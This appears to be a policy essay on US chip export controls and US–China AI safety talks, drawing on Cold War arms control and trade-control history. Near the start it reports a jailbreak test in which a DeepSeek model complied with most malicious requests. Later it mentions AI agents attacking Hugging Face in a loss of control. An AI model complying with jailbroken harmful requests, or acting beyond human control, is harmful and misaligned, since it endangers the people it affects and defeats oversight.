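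Anthropic defends America's lead as a safety measure. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, it argues, companies in both countries may release models before testing them properly, and governments may put off regulation. It also says Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a bigger gap would make them safer. Xiaomeng Lu's account suggests the opposite, because she thinks Beijing began to take model safety seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier.

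American officials share some of this reasoning. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that he didn't think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought Anthropic had failed to explain how safety talks would survive tighter controls. Domino Theory quotes him warning that Anthropic's way of describing Chinese AI would make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". *Export Controls Are AI Safety* accepts that controls hinder engagement, but still ranks controls combined with some engagement above either alone.

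Others oppose trading chip access for safety commitments because they want to protect the safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject any deal in which China gets better chips for restricting its open-source models. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with each country acting on what it learns whether or not the other does. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when to announce it, but neither made its restraint depend on the other's. They also insist that Washington shouldn't use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

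This avoids the credibility problem, because neither country has to believe a threat or a promise. It should work for measures a country would want anyway, such as testing models before release. It can't do much for a level cap, which the leader would accept only if the laggard were bound too. MacCarthy and Schonander leave red lines until the two sides have built some trust.

### Why a permanent security measure is a poor bargaining chip

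Sanctions are useful in a negotiation when the other side can end them by changing its behavior. A safety pact would not change Washington's reasons for the chip controls, such as China's military ambitions and the need to stay ahead. Chinese leaders could therefore expect the controls to continue after they signed, or to return under another name.

These reasons are also awkward for an American president who wants to make the trade. If advanced chips would help China's military, they would do so even if China agreed to test its models, and critics will ask why selling them is safe enough after a pact when it was too dangerous before. Each official who calls the controls vital to national security makes it harder for a later official to give them up.

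A restriction gives the United States leverage only if it hurts China, because China has no reason to make concessions to remove a rule that barely affects it. The controls China would most want lifted are probably those on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, because they stop it from producing enough good chips of its own. Lifting them would also be the hardest to undo, since a factory keeps its machines after a deal collapses. So the United States has the strongest reason to keep the controls that give it the most leverage.

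Both points can be right. A restriction is useful in bargaining only if it hurts China and the United States has its own reason to want it gone. The warships the United States offered to scrap at the Washington Conference met both conditions, since Japan feared them and American taxpayers had good reason not to pay to finish them. If the American government sees only benefits in the chip controls, it has nothing similar to offer.

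The November rule on remote access might come closest to a usable bargaining tool. Losing rented compute will probably hurt Chinese companies. Renting it to them under licence would cost American companies little and earn them money, and officials could issue the licences for a few months at a time and renew them only while China kept its side of an agreement. But Washington attached no safety condition to the rule. It would have to announce what China could do to regain access, then keep to those terms even when another dispute made it tempting to refuse.

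Neither throttling nor relief works if the rules are easy to evade. A Chinese company that can smuggle chips or rent them through a front company has little to fear from throttling or to gain from relief. According to Rhodium Group, either policy requires closing those routes.

### What Congress could block

The president can loosen or tighten most chip controls through the Commerce Department without a vote in Congress, so threats and offers are quick to carry out and quick to undo. Congress has been trying to reduce this freedom. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills while the administration was allowing more sales, a combination that Chatham House calls "the worst of both worlds". Amodei supports two of the pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. As introduced, OVERWATCH would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going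 to China.

The Nvidia scandal has strengthened these efforts. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" while claiming to want to win the AI race. Democrats won control of Congress that month, and their leaders presented the result partly as a rebuke of the technology lobby. They may be reluctant to approve a deal that sends Nvidia's chips to China, even one with safety commitments.

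A law that locked in the controls would make throttling more credible, because Beijing could no longer hope to talk the president out of it. But the president also couldn't promise to lift the controls in return for concessions. Congress could avoid this by writing conditions for lifting them into the law, for example by allowing sales once inspectors had confirmed that China was keeping to a limit on training compute. If the president vetoed a law he thought went too far, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Without any law, Beijing can count on relief from Trump only until his term ends in January 2029, because the next president could reverse it.

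## Cold War trade controls beside arms treaties

Washington may still want safety agreements with Beijing even if it refuses to trade away its chip controls. It was in a similar position for most of the Cold War, when it restricted Soviet access to Western technology while signing arms treaties with Moscow. Controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons have caused more trouble for the treaties covering the same materials.

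### CoCom and the nuclear treaties

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on trade with communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, which had to be unanimous. They kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines, and they argued mostly about the civilian list. During the Korean War they restricted trade with China even more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, and they ended that difference in 1957.

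CoCom's purpose was to preserve the West's lead in military technology. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact's numbers, so in the early 1950s it decided to rely on better weapons, which committed it to controlling exports of militarily useful technology. People who want chip controls to protect the American lead in AI make much the same argument.

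President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles. The interim agreement known as SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. CoCom's list hardly changed, going from 156 items in September 1969 to 151 in September 1972. But its members approved many more exceptions, worth $124 million in 1972, up from $56 million in 1971. The United States made about half the requests, often for computers. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) links the easing of trade controls in these years to Nixon's pursuit of détente, his policy of relaxing tensions with Moscow.

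The treaties and the trade controls mostly restricted different things. SALT I limited the number of missile launchers, and the Soviet Union could build all the launchers it was allowed without Western help. The agreement let each side improve its missiles, for example by fitting several warheads to each one, as the United States had already begun to do. CoCom's civilian list was meant to slow such improvements. The 1972 agreements also did not require either country to supply technology, so the Soviet Union could not accuse the United States of breaking them by refusing to sell it a computer.

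CoCom operated for almost the whole Cold War, so every arms agreement from those decades was bound to coincide with it, and the overlap does not show that CoCom did no harm to arms control. The events of 1987 are more informative, because the allies were tightening their controls while the United States and the Soviet Union were finishing the INF Treaty.

### Propellers and missiles in 1987

Early in 1987 a scandal broke over four Japanese milling machines sold to the Soviet Union. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* describes each machine as two storeys high, over 220 tonnes, and able to shape ship propellers 30 feet across. A Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB had arranged to buy them from Toshiba Machine in 1981 for about $17 million, with computer controls from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade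 ministry that it was exporting a simpler model for a civilian plant that would help the electricity industry, but the machines went to a submarine factory in Leningrad.

The Pentagon said the illegal sales had made Soviet submarines much quieter and that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Congress considered banning all Toshiba imports for at least two years. An American government paper later declassified by the CIA (1987) records that Japan and Norway had both strengthened their export laws by September. The court fine was only $15,000, but Japan also barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Eastern bloc for a year and doubled its number of export investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

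In a text dated 18 September 1987, the Reagan administration defended CoCom as the protector of the West's "qualitative technology edge" and cited the propeller case as an example of the damage that evasion could do (Reagan Library, 1987). The same day, Reagan announced an agreement in principle with Moscow on the INF Treaty, which he and Gorbachev signed on 8 December.

The scandal had little to do with the INF Treaty. Quiet propellers made submarines harder to find, but no arms treaty limited how quiet submarines could be, and the INF Treaty covered only missiles launched from land. The Soviet Union needed nothing from the West to destroy those missiles. Export controls did get in the way when an arms proposal depended on sharing technology, as Gorbachev's retort about dairy machinery at Reykjavik showed.

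### When trade and arms control collided

Congress tied trade to Soviet behavior much more directly in the 1970s. In August 1972, the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants a very high exit tax, which fell mainly on Jews trying to leave. That October, the two governments signed a trade agreement that would have given Soviet goods the normal, lower American tariffs. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded to the tax with an amendment linking the lower tariffs, and American credits, to freer emigration. It became law on 3 January 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*.

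Moscow had been willing to let more people emigrate under an informal understanding, but it would not publicly admit to a bargain. In December 1974 it published a letter disputing the American account of what it had promised. Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1975) describes Kissinger reading the news and complaining angrily that Moscow should have warned him. On 14 January 1975 Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the trade agreement into force.

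People disagreed at the time about why Moscow rejected the trade deal. More than 100 Soviet Jews signed a letter blaming a $300 million limit that Congress had put on export credits, not Jackson's amendment, according to JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due*. If they were right, Moscow rejected the deal because it had become less valuable, and the amendment's public condition mattered less. Both explanations are plausible, since the amendment made the agreement politically harder for Moscow to accept while the credit limit reduced its benefits.

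The attempt at linkage ended the trade agreement, but arms control continued. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) follows its chapter on the Soviet rejection with one on further arms talks. The 1972 treaties stayed in force, and Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed a second agreement on long-range weapons, SALT II, in June 1979.

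Jackson–Vanik is more discouraging for anyone who wants to offer China relief from chip controls in return for a safety pact. A proud government may refuse terms once they are written into law, even if it would have met them quietly. The amendment also long outlasted its purpose. Congress lifted it for Russia only in 2012, more than 20 years after the Soviet Union collapsed, in an act that also imposed new human rights sanctions.

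Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II before he imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union, so the treaty is a weaker example of sanctions destroying an arms agreement than it first seems. Both steps followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter stopped most grain sales and restricted technology exports, and Washington began to refuse nearly all CoCom exceptions for the Soviet Union, a policy it kept until 1989. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

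The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan led the United States both to impose sanctions and to delay ratifying SALT II, which was already in trouble in the Senate. Both governments said they would observe the treaty's main limits anyway, and the United States did so until November 1986, when it deliberately exceeded one of them. So even an unratified agreement restrained the two countries for several years despite the sanctions. The INF Treaty followed while the United States was still refusing exceptions to CoCom export controls. A crisis over Taiwan would probably endanger an AI agreement more than export controls that both governments had already lived with for years, because the crisis could bring new sanctions and make ratification impossible in the same week.

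### The Australia Group and the promise of peaceful exchange

The Australia Group's controls overlap with the arms treaties alongside them much more than CoCom's did. The group began in 1985 after Iraq made chemical weapons with materials bought through legitimate trade (Australia Group, 2005). Its members now include 42 countries and the European Union. They agree on lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment to control, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

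The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, ban weapons made from these same materials. Both also provide for access to the materials for peaceful use. Article X of the biological treaty gives members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and requires them to avoid hampering one another's development. Soviet-bloc governments introduced the idea in a 1971 draft, in language close to that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The provision gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons another reason to join.

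Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar promise. It forbids members to keep restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are "incompatible" with their treaty obligations. Most of the legal dispute is about what counts as incompatible.

Many developing countries think the Australia Group breaks these promises. A country can join both treaties, accept inspections of its chemical industry and still find that a group it doesn't belong to has restricted its purchases. In March 2026 Uganda's ambassador delivered the *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2026) for the movement and China at the body that runs the chemical treaty. It called for an end to discriminatory restrictions, which it said damaged the treaty's long-term viability and trust among its members. Iran has called Article X the "legal guarantor" of developing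 countries' access to science and technology.

The Group's members reply that the treaties also require controls. Under Article III of the biological treaty and Article I of the chemical one, governments must not help anyone make the banned weapons. The Australia Group has argued in a statement that export licensing fulfils this duty and is consistent with Article XI, because it is "focussed solely on preventing assistance to activities banned" by the treaty. The Australia Group (2026) added after its June meeting that controls make trade possible by giving exporters confidence that buyers will not misuse sensitive goods. This is a reasonable defence of controls in general, but a weaker answer to a country that exporters wrongly suspect, since that country has no neutral body to appeal to.

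In August 1992, weeks before negotiators finished the chemical treaty, the Group's members promised to review their controls, aiming to remove them for countries that complied with the treaty. That November, a British minister repeated the promise of a review but said Britain would also seek to maintain effective controls, according to Hansard (1992). The Group still operates 34 years later, and developing countries still complain about it.

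Even so, the chemical treaty has been a success. Almost every country has joined it, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. So export controls can coexist with a treaty on the technology they restrict. It probably helped that the ban was the same for everyone, and that most members could buy the chemicals they needed.

### The 2001 biological weapons protocol

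The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Negotiators worked for six and a half years on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. By 2001, export controls were one of the most bitter disputes in the talks.

Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, describes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) what Iran, India, Pakistan and China had proposed. Exporting countries would have had to license a sale if the buyer's government promised to use the goods peacefully. A country that was refused could have appealed to a panel of experts, whose majority decision would have been binding. Members would also have had to "invalidate" existing groups such as the Australia Group. Ward objects that an exporting country with secret evidence of a weapons program would have had to either allow the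 sale or reveal its intelligence to the panel.

In March 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text that left out most of these demands. China responded by calling for the "abolishment of discriminatory export control arrangements", and Iran said there would be no protocol unless the question of transfers was settled.

On 25 July the United States rejected the text and said that no changes could make it acceptable. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in a speech reprinted in the Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He argued mainly that inspections would not work. Thousands of American facilities could be relevant, he said, small laboratories could hide weapons work, and visits might expose business secrets and research on biological defence. He also insisted that the biological treaty was "a disarmament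 treaty, not a trade treaty", and refused to give up existing export controls in return for a new agreement.

A senior official told reporters the same day that the protocol created security risks to defence research, companies' intellectual property and the export control groups (Kellerhals, 2001, *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*). The official suggested expanding the Australia Group's work as one alternative.

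It is hard to find a threat to export controls in the 2001 draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Pearson, Dando and Sims (*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, 2001) point out that Article 7 of the draft required every member to regulate transfers of dangerous agents and equipment. They accuse Mahley, the US negotiator, of attacking another delegation's speech instead of the text. Ward, who opposed the protocol, agrees with these supporters of it that Tóth, the chairman of the negotiations, had largely sidestepped the demands on export controls. US officials may have feared that Tóth would have to concede more to get Iran and China to sign.

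It is less certain whether the talks would have succeeded without the American rejection. Rissanen's (2001) report from the negotiations, *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, counted about 50 countries, nearly all of those taking part, as willing to finish the protocol based on Tóth's text. Iran, Cuba and India had become more positive that week. But some diplomats suspected that a few governments were showing support only to look good, because they expected the United States to say no. Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway, since every country had a veto and several still wanted changes that the West could not accept.

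Export controls were probably not the main reason for the American rejection, because Washington thought the inspections were worthless whatever happened to the Australia Group. The controls did more damage earlier, by giving countries that wanted technology a reason to withhold consent from a security agreement.

Governments are still trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes a laboratory network, training and a better database for offers of help under Article X, but that part of the draft would not remove export controls. The group needs consensus, and its August 2026 session produced only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

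### Which case AI resembles

The nuclear treaties limited missiles, while CoCom restricted machine tools and computers. The Australia Group, however, controls the same materials that the chemical and biological weapons treaties govern, so its members have to explain why a country that accepts the treaties still can't buy these materials freely.

A binding limit on frontier AI would be more like the Australia Group's case, because negotiators would probably write the limit in terms of compute, and the United States restricts the chips that provide it. In the earlier example with tighter chip controls, American systems reach a score of 120 after four years and Chinese systems reach 92. A level cap of 110 would hold American systems at 110 and leave Chinese systems at 92. China would be allowed another 18 points but might not be able to get the chips to reach them, so the cap would lose much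 of its appeal to China.

The Australia Group can argue that it restricts only what would help someone make a banned weapon. Washington would also find it hard to make that argument for chip controls, because American officials and companies say openly that the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead. CoCom had the same purpose, but it didn't restrict what the Soviet Union needed to reach the limits in its treaties.

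Negotiators could leave out any promise of access, as the nuclear treaties of 1972 and 1987 did, to avoid a legal dispute like the one over Articles X and XI. But China has asked for access in each of its main proposals on AI governance, and it would have less to gain from a cap that didn't include access.

An incident hotline, a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, or an exchange of testing methods would be closer to the CoCom case. China can do all of these with the chips it has, and none would entitle it to more chips. The United States could tighten its controls and still keep such an agreement, much as it did with the INF Treaty in 1987.

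The superpowers jointly applied one kind of export control, on transfers to other countries. In the ABM Treaty, each promised not to transfer missile defence systems to other countries. In 1975 the Soviet Union joined the United States and five other suppliers in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports. CoCom was still restricting sales to the Soviet Union itself at the time. The United States and China might agree on a similar rule against giving dangerous AI systems to third parties. China is drafting its own controls on AI exports, and it would presumably accept such a rule more easily than chip controls, because the two countries would together decide what others may have.

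## US–China AI talks while chip controls tightened, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have kept meeting about AI since 2023 despite some badly timed new export controls, much as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while CoCom's controls were in force. But formal US–China talks on AI risks lapsed for about two years.

| Date | Meeting | American restrictions around that time | Result on AI |
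|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; Biden and Xi in California | October rule ends sales of the H800 | Shared statement of risks, promise of government talks |
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Some licences to supply Huawei revoked a week earlier | Exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | New limits on high-bandwidth memory 16 days later | Pledge on human control of nuclear weapons |
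| October 2025 | Trump and Xi in Busan | Washington postpones one rule | None |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | H200 sales allowed under licence | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He in New York | Distillation advisory 12 days earlier | First exchange; US proposes a notification system |
| 24–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | As above | Dialogue and incident channel agreed |
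| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Remote-access rule three days earlier | Understanding on humans in military decisions, as Bessent describes it |

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023. On 15 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that officials would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, despite openly disagreeing about the controls. Xi complained that American technology restrictions were a way to contain China. Biden answered that he would continue to prevent American technology from being used against American security.

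American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risks. A week earlier, Washington had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced that tariffs on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50%. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander think this mismatch is why the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

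In separate accounts of the meeting, the United States said it had expressed concern about misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected sternly to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI and argued for the United Nations as the main forum for governing it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the United States called the meeting "candid and constructive" and China called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". So the controls took up time that the two teams could have spent on safety, but China came to the meeting and complained about them instead of staying away.

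That August, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spent two days in Beijing with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. The Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, indicated that a second round of AI talks would follow. That round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 2 December, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added 140 entities to its blacklist. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear pledge. Withdrawing it would have made little sense as retaliation, because each country has its own reasons for not letting a machine start a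 nuclear war.

China sometimes breaks off security talks in protest. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not taken a comparable step against the AI talks over chip controls, which suggests that it either objects less to the controls than to the arms sales or finds the AI talks more useful than the nuclear ones.

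### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 to settle a trade dispute. China promised to effectively remove its export controls on rare earths and to stop retaliating against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In return, the United States put off several measures, including a new export rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms, which it delayed until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. Washington was willing to bargain over an export control, but it did so for minerals and an end to the trade dispute, and the deal did not cover AI safety.

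AI became a subject for the US and Chinese presidents again in 2026, a change MacCarthy and Schonander trace to the American model Claude Mythos. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries but none in China, so that they could strengthen their defences. Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

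This episode gives the incentive argument some support. Chinese institutions faced a dangerous capability they could not examine, and their government agreed to talks on AI within six weeks. But Mythos alarmed Americans too, and a government worried about cyberattacks has reason to talk whether it is ahead or behind in AI. The talks were also not about limiting such models.

After the two presidents met in Beijing in mid-May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments had agreed to hold a dialogue but did not say what it would cover. Ahead of the summit, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, had talked about checking the brakes before setting off, which suggests a wider agenda than keeping models from terrorists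 and criminals.

Neither side focused on chips. Fudan University quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying during the visit that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". The next day, Trump at first said the issue hadn't come up, then added that China had not approved purchases of the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips.

Little happened in public for the next four months. MacCarthy and Schonander report a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's seven most senior leaders, which would have given the talks authority but not expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies that could contribute, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or conducting the diplomacy. China has a similar problem with its ministries. A commentary from Tsinghua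 University complained that Beijing had not published clear goals, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda.

Some Americans who worry about China wanted the talks for another reason. Jeannette Chu, who worked on export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued that dialogue shows Washington what China is doing in AI and where it is vulnerable. She also mentioned "how to exploit" those vulnerabilities, Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Her argument helps explain why a supporter of strict controls might back the talks, but it would also give Chinese officials a reason to say very little in them.

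### New York and Washington

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026, twelve days after the American advisory on distillation. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and might hold another round in two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

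The notification system was therefore only an American proposal at that point. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and doesn't mention notification. On 24 September China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

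Including AI in the trade talks gave the AI dialogue two powerful sponsors who already met regularly. It also put economic officials in charge of a technical subject and tied the dialogue to a trade relationship that could break down for reasons unrelated to AI.

By the end of that week, the American proposal had become an agreement. After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments published lists of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, which has the same three items.

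The clearest difference is in the name, which uses "AI" in the Chinese list and "super intelligence" in the American one. The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum would be separate from the AI channel, but a serious AI incident could easily involve both.

Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each country would have to tell the other. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, for example, was a serious loss of control. Washington might not have considered it a threat to national security, but Beijing would probably have wanted to know about it. By 17 November the two governments had still not said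 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Analysts whom Lim and Kok interviewed disagreed about how useful the proposal would be. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought it could become the first US–China mechanism for AI crises, and saw its reliance on shared vulnerability rather than strategic trust as an advantage. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help each government understand the other's intentions in the first hours of a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two countries would use the mechanism well. He also pointed out that it leaves out companies, which would usually be the first to know that one of their models had done something dangerous.

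Earlier hotlines give reason for doubt, because Beijing has twice chosen not to answer in a crisis when the means of communication existed. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

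The two governments wanted different things from the wider relationship. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

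Both lists also commit the countries to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, then defined fairness as "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A policy of widening the American lead in compute is hard to reconcile with that definition. If Beijing wanted to end the AI talks over chip controls, it could accuse Washington of breaking this commitment.

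### The Nvidia scandal and a rule before the summit

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to avoid misunderstandings and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that neither side should have illusions about their differences on AI.

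*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an account in which Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia two days later, after revelations of extramarital relationships, including one with an alleged Chinese spy. In this account, the scandal strengthened demands for stricter controls. Several export control bills were already part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and they had the support of the Democratic leader in the House and apparently of the Republican speaker. Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, called for a complete ban on selling advanced semiconductors there.

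The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke thought the scandal had ended "already faint hopes" for cooperation on AI safety, but MacCarthy expected the dialogue to survive. He argues that Beijing doesn't want to depend on American chips, because Washington could cut them off at any time, and that it has accepted being behind in training chips for a while. On that view, tighter controls deny China chips it had already decided to do without.

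His argument explains China's calm about the H200 better than it explains what came next. On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting American chips abroad, which Chinese companies were doing on a large scale.

Trump and Xi met as planned, for an hour, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Bessent said afterwards that the Huang affair had not come up. Thorbecke was wrong if she meant that the two sides would stop talking, but she might still be right about cooperation that requires concessions.

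### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the most specific account, telling CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called it one of the main achievements of the trip, AsiaOne reported.

The Chinese version is more general. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi said the two countries should increase contacts and coordination, prevent AI risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His statement covers all AI but doesn't mention military decisions. Xi was also saying what the countries should do, whereas Bessent described something they had agreed. The two accounts are compatible, but the understanding Bessent described is less firmly established than the 2024 nuclear pledge, which both governments announced in the same terms.

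Its scope is also uncertain. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of "any" military decision, then of "major military actions", then of launching a "major military operation". A rule about any decision would cover a drone that picks its own target or a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react, but a rule about launching major operations would cover neither. The narrower rule would still go further than the 2024 pledge because it includes conventional war, but it would change very little for armed forces whose commanders already expect to make such decisions themselves. Neither version includes a way to verify compliance, and one would be hard to design because an inspector can't easily tell from outside whether a person or a program chose a target.

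Some reports, including *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) from BigGo Finance, a minor financial news site, claimed that the leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Bessent's account nor the line from Xi supports this. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. The phrase may be a loose description of the military understanding, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a separate agreement on how companies develop AI.

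Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met that day and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Xi's sharpest warning to Trump was about Taiwan, which he said the United States had to handle properly to avoid serious upheaval in relations. On trade, he asked only for better communication and for each side to address the other's concerns.

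Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks and said the new rules had curtailed remote access.

### Coexistence, or talks that cost little

Beijing did not cancel the New York meeting after the distillation advisory or give Trump a cool reception in Shenzhen after the remote-access rule. This is better evidence that controls and talks can coexist than the Cold War treaties provide, because here both concern the same technology.

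This has not been a very hard test, however, because Washington has loosened some controls while tightening others. The Busan deal held back the affiliates rule, and Chinese companies could have bought H200s throughout 2026 if their government had let them. The distillation advisory accused companies but did not itself cut them off from anything. Only the remote-access rule threatened access to a large amount of compute, and its February licensing deadline was still three months away when Xi met Trump at the airport. Chinese companies had probably lost very little by then.

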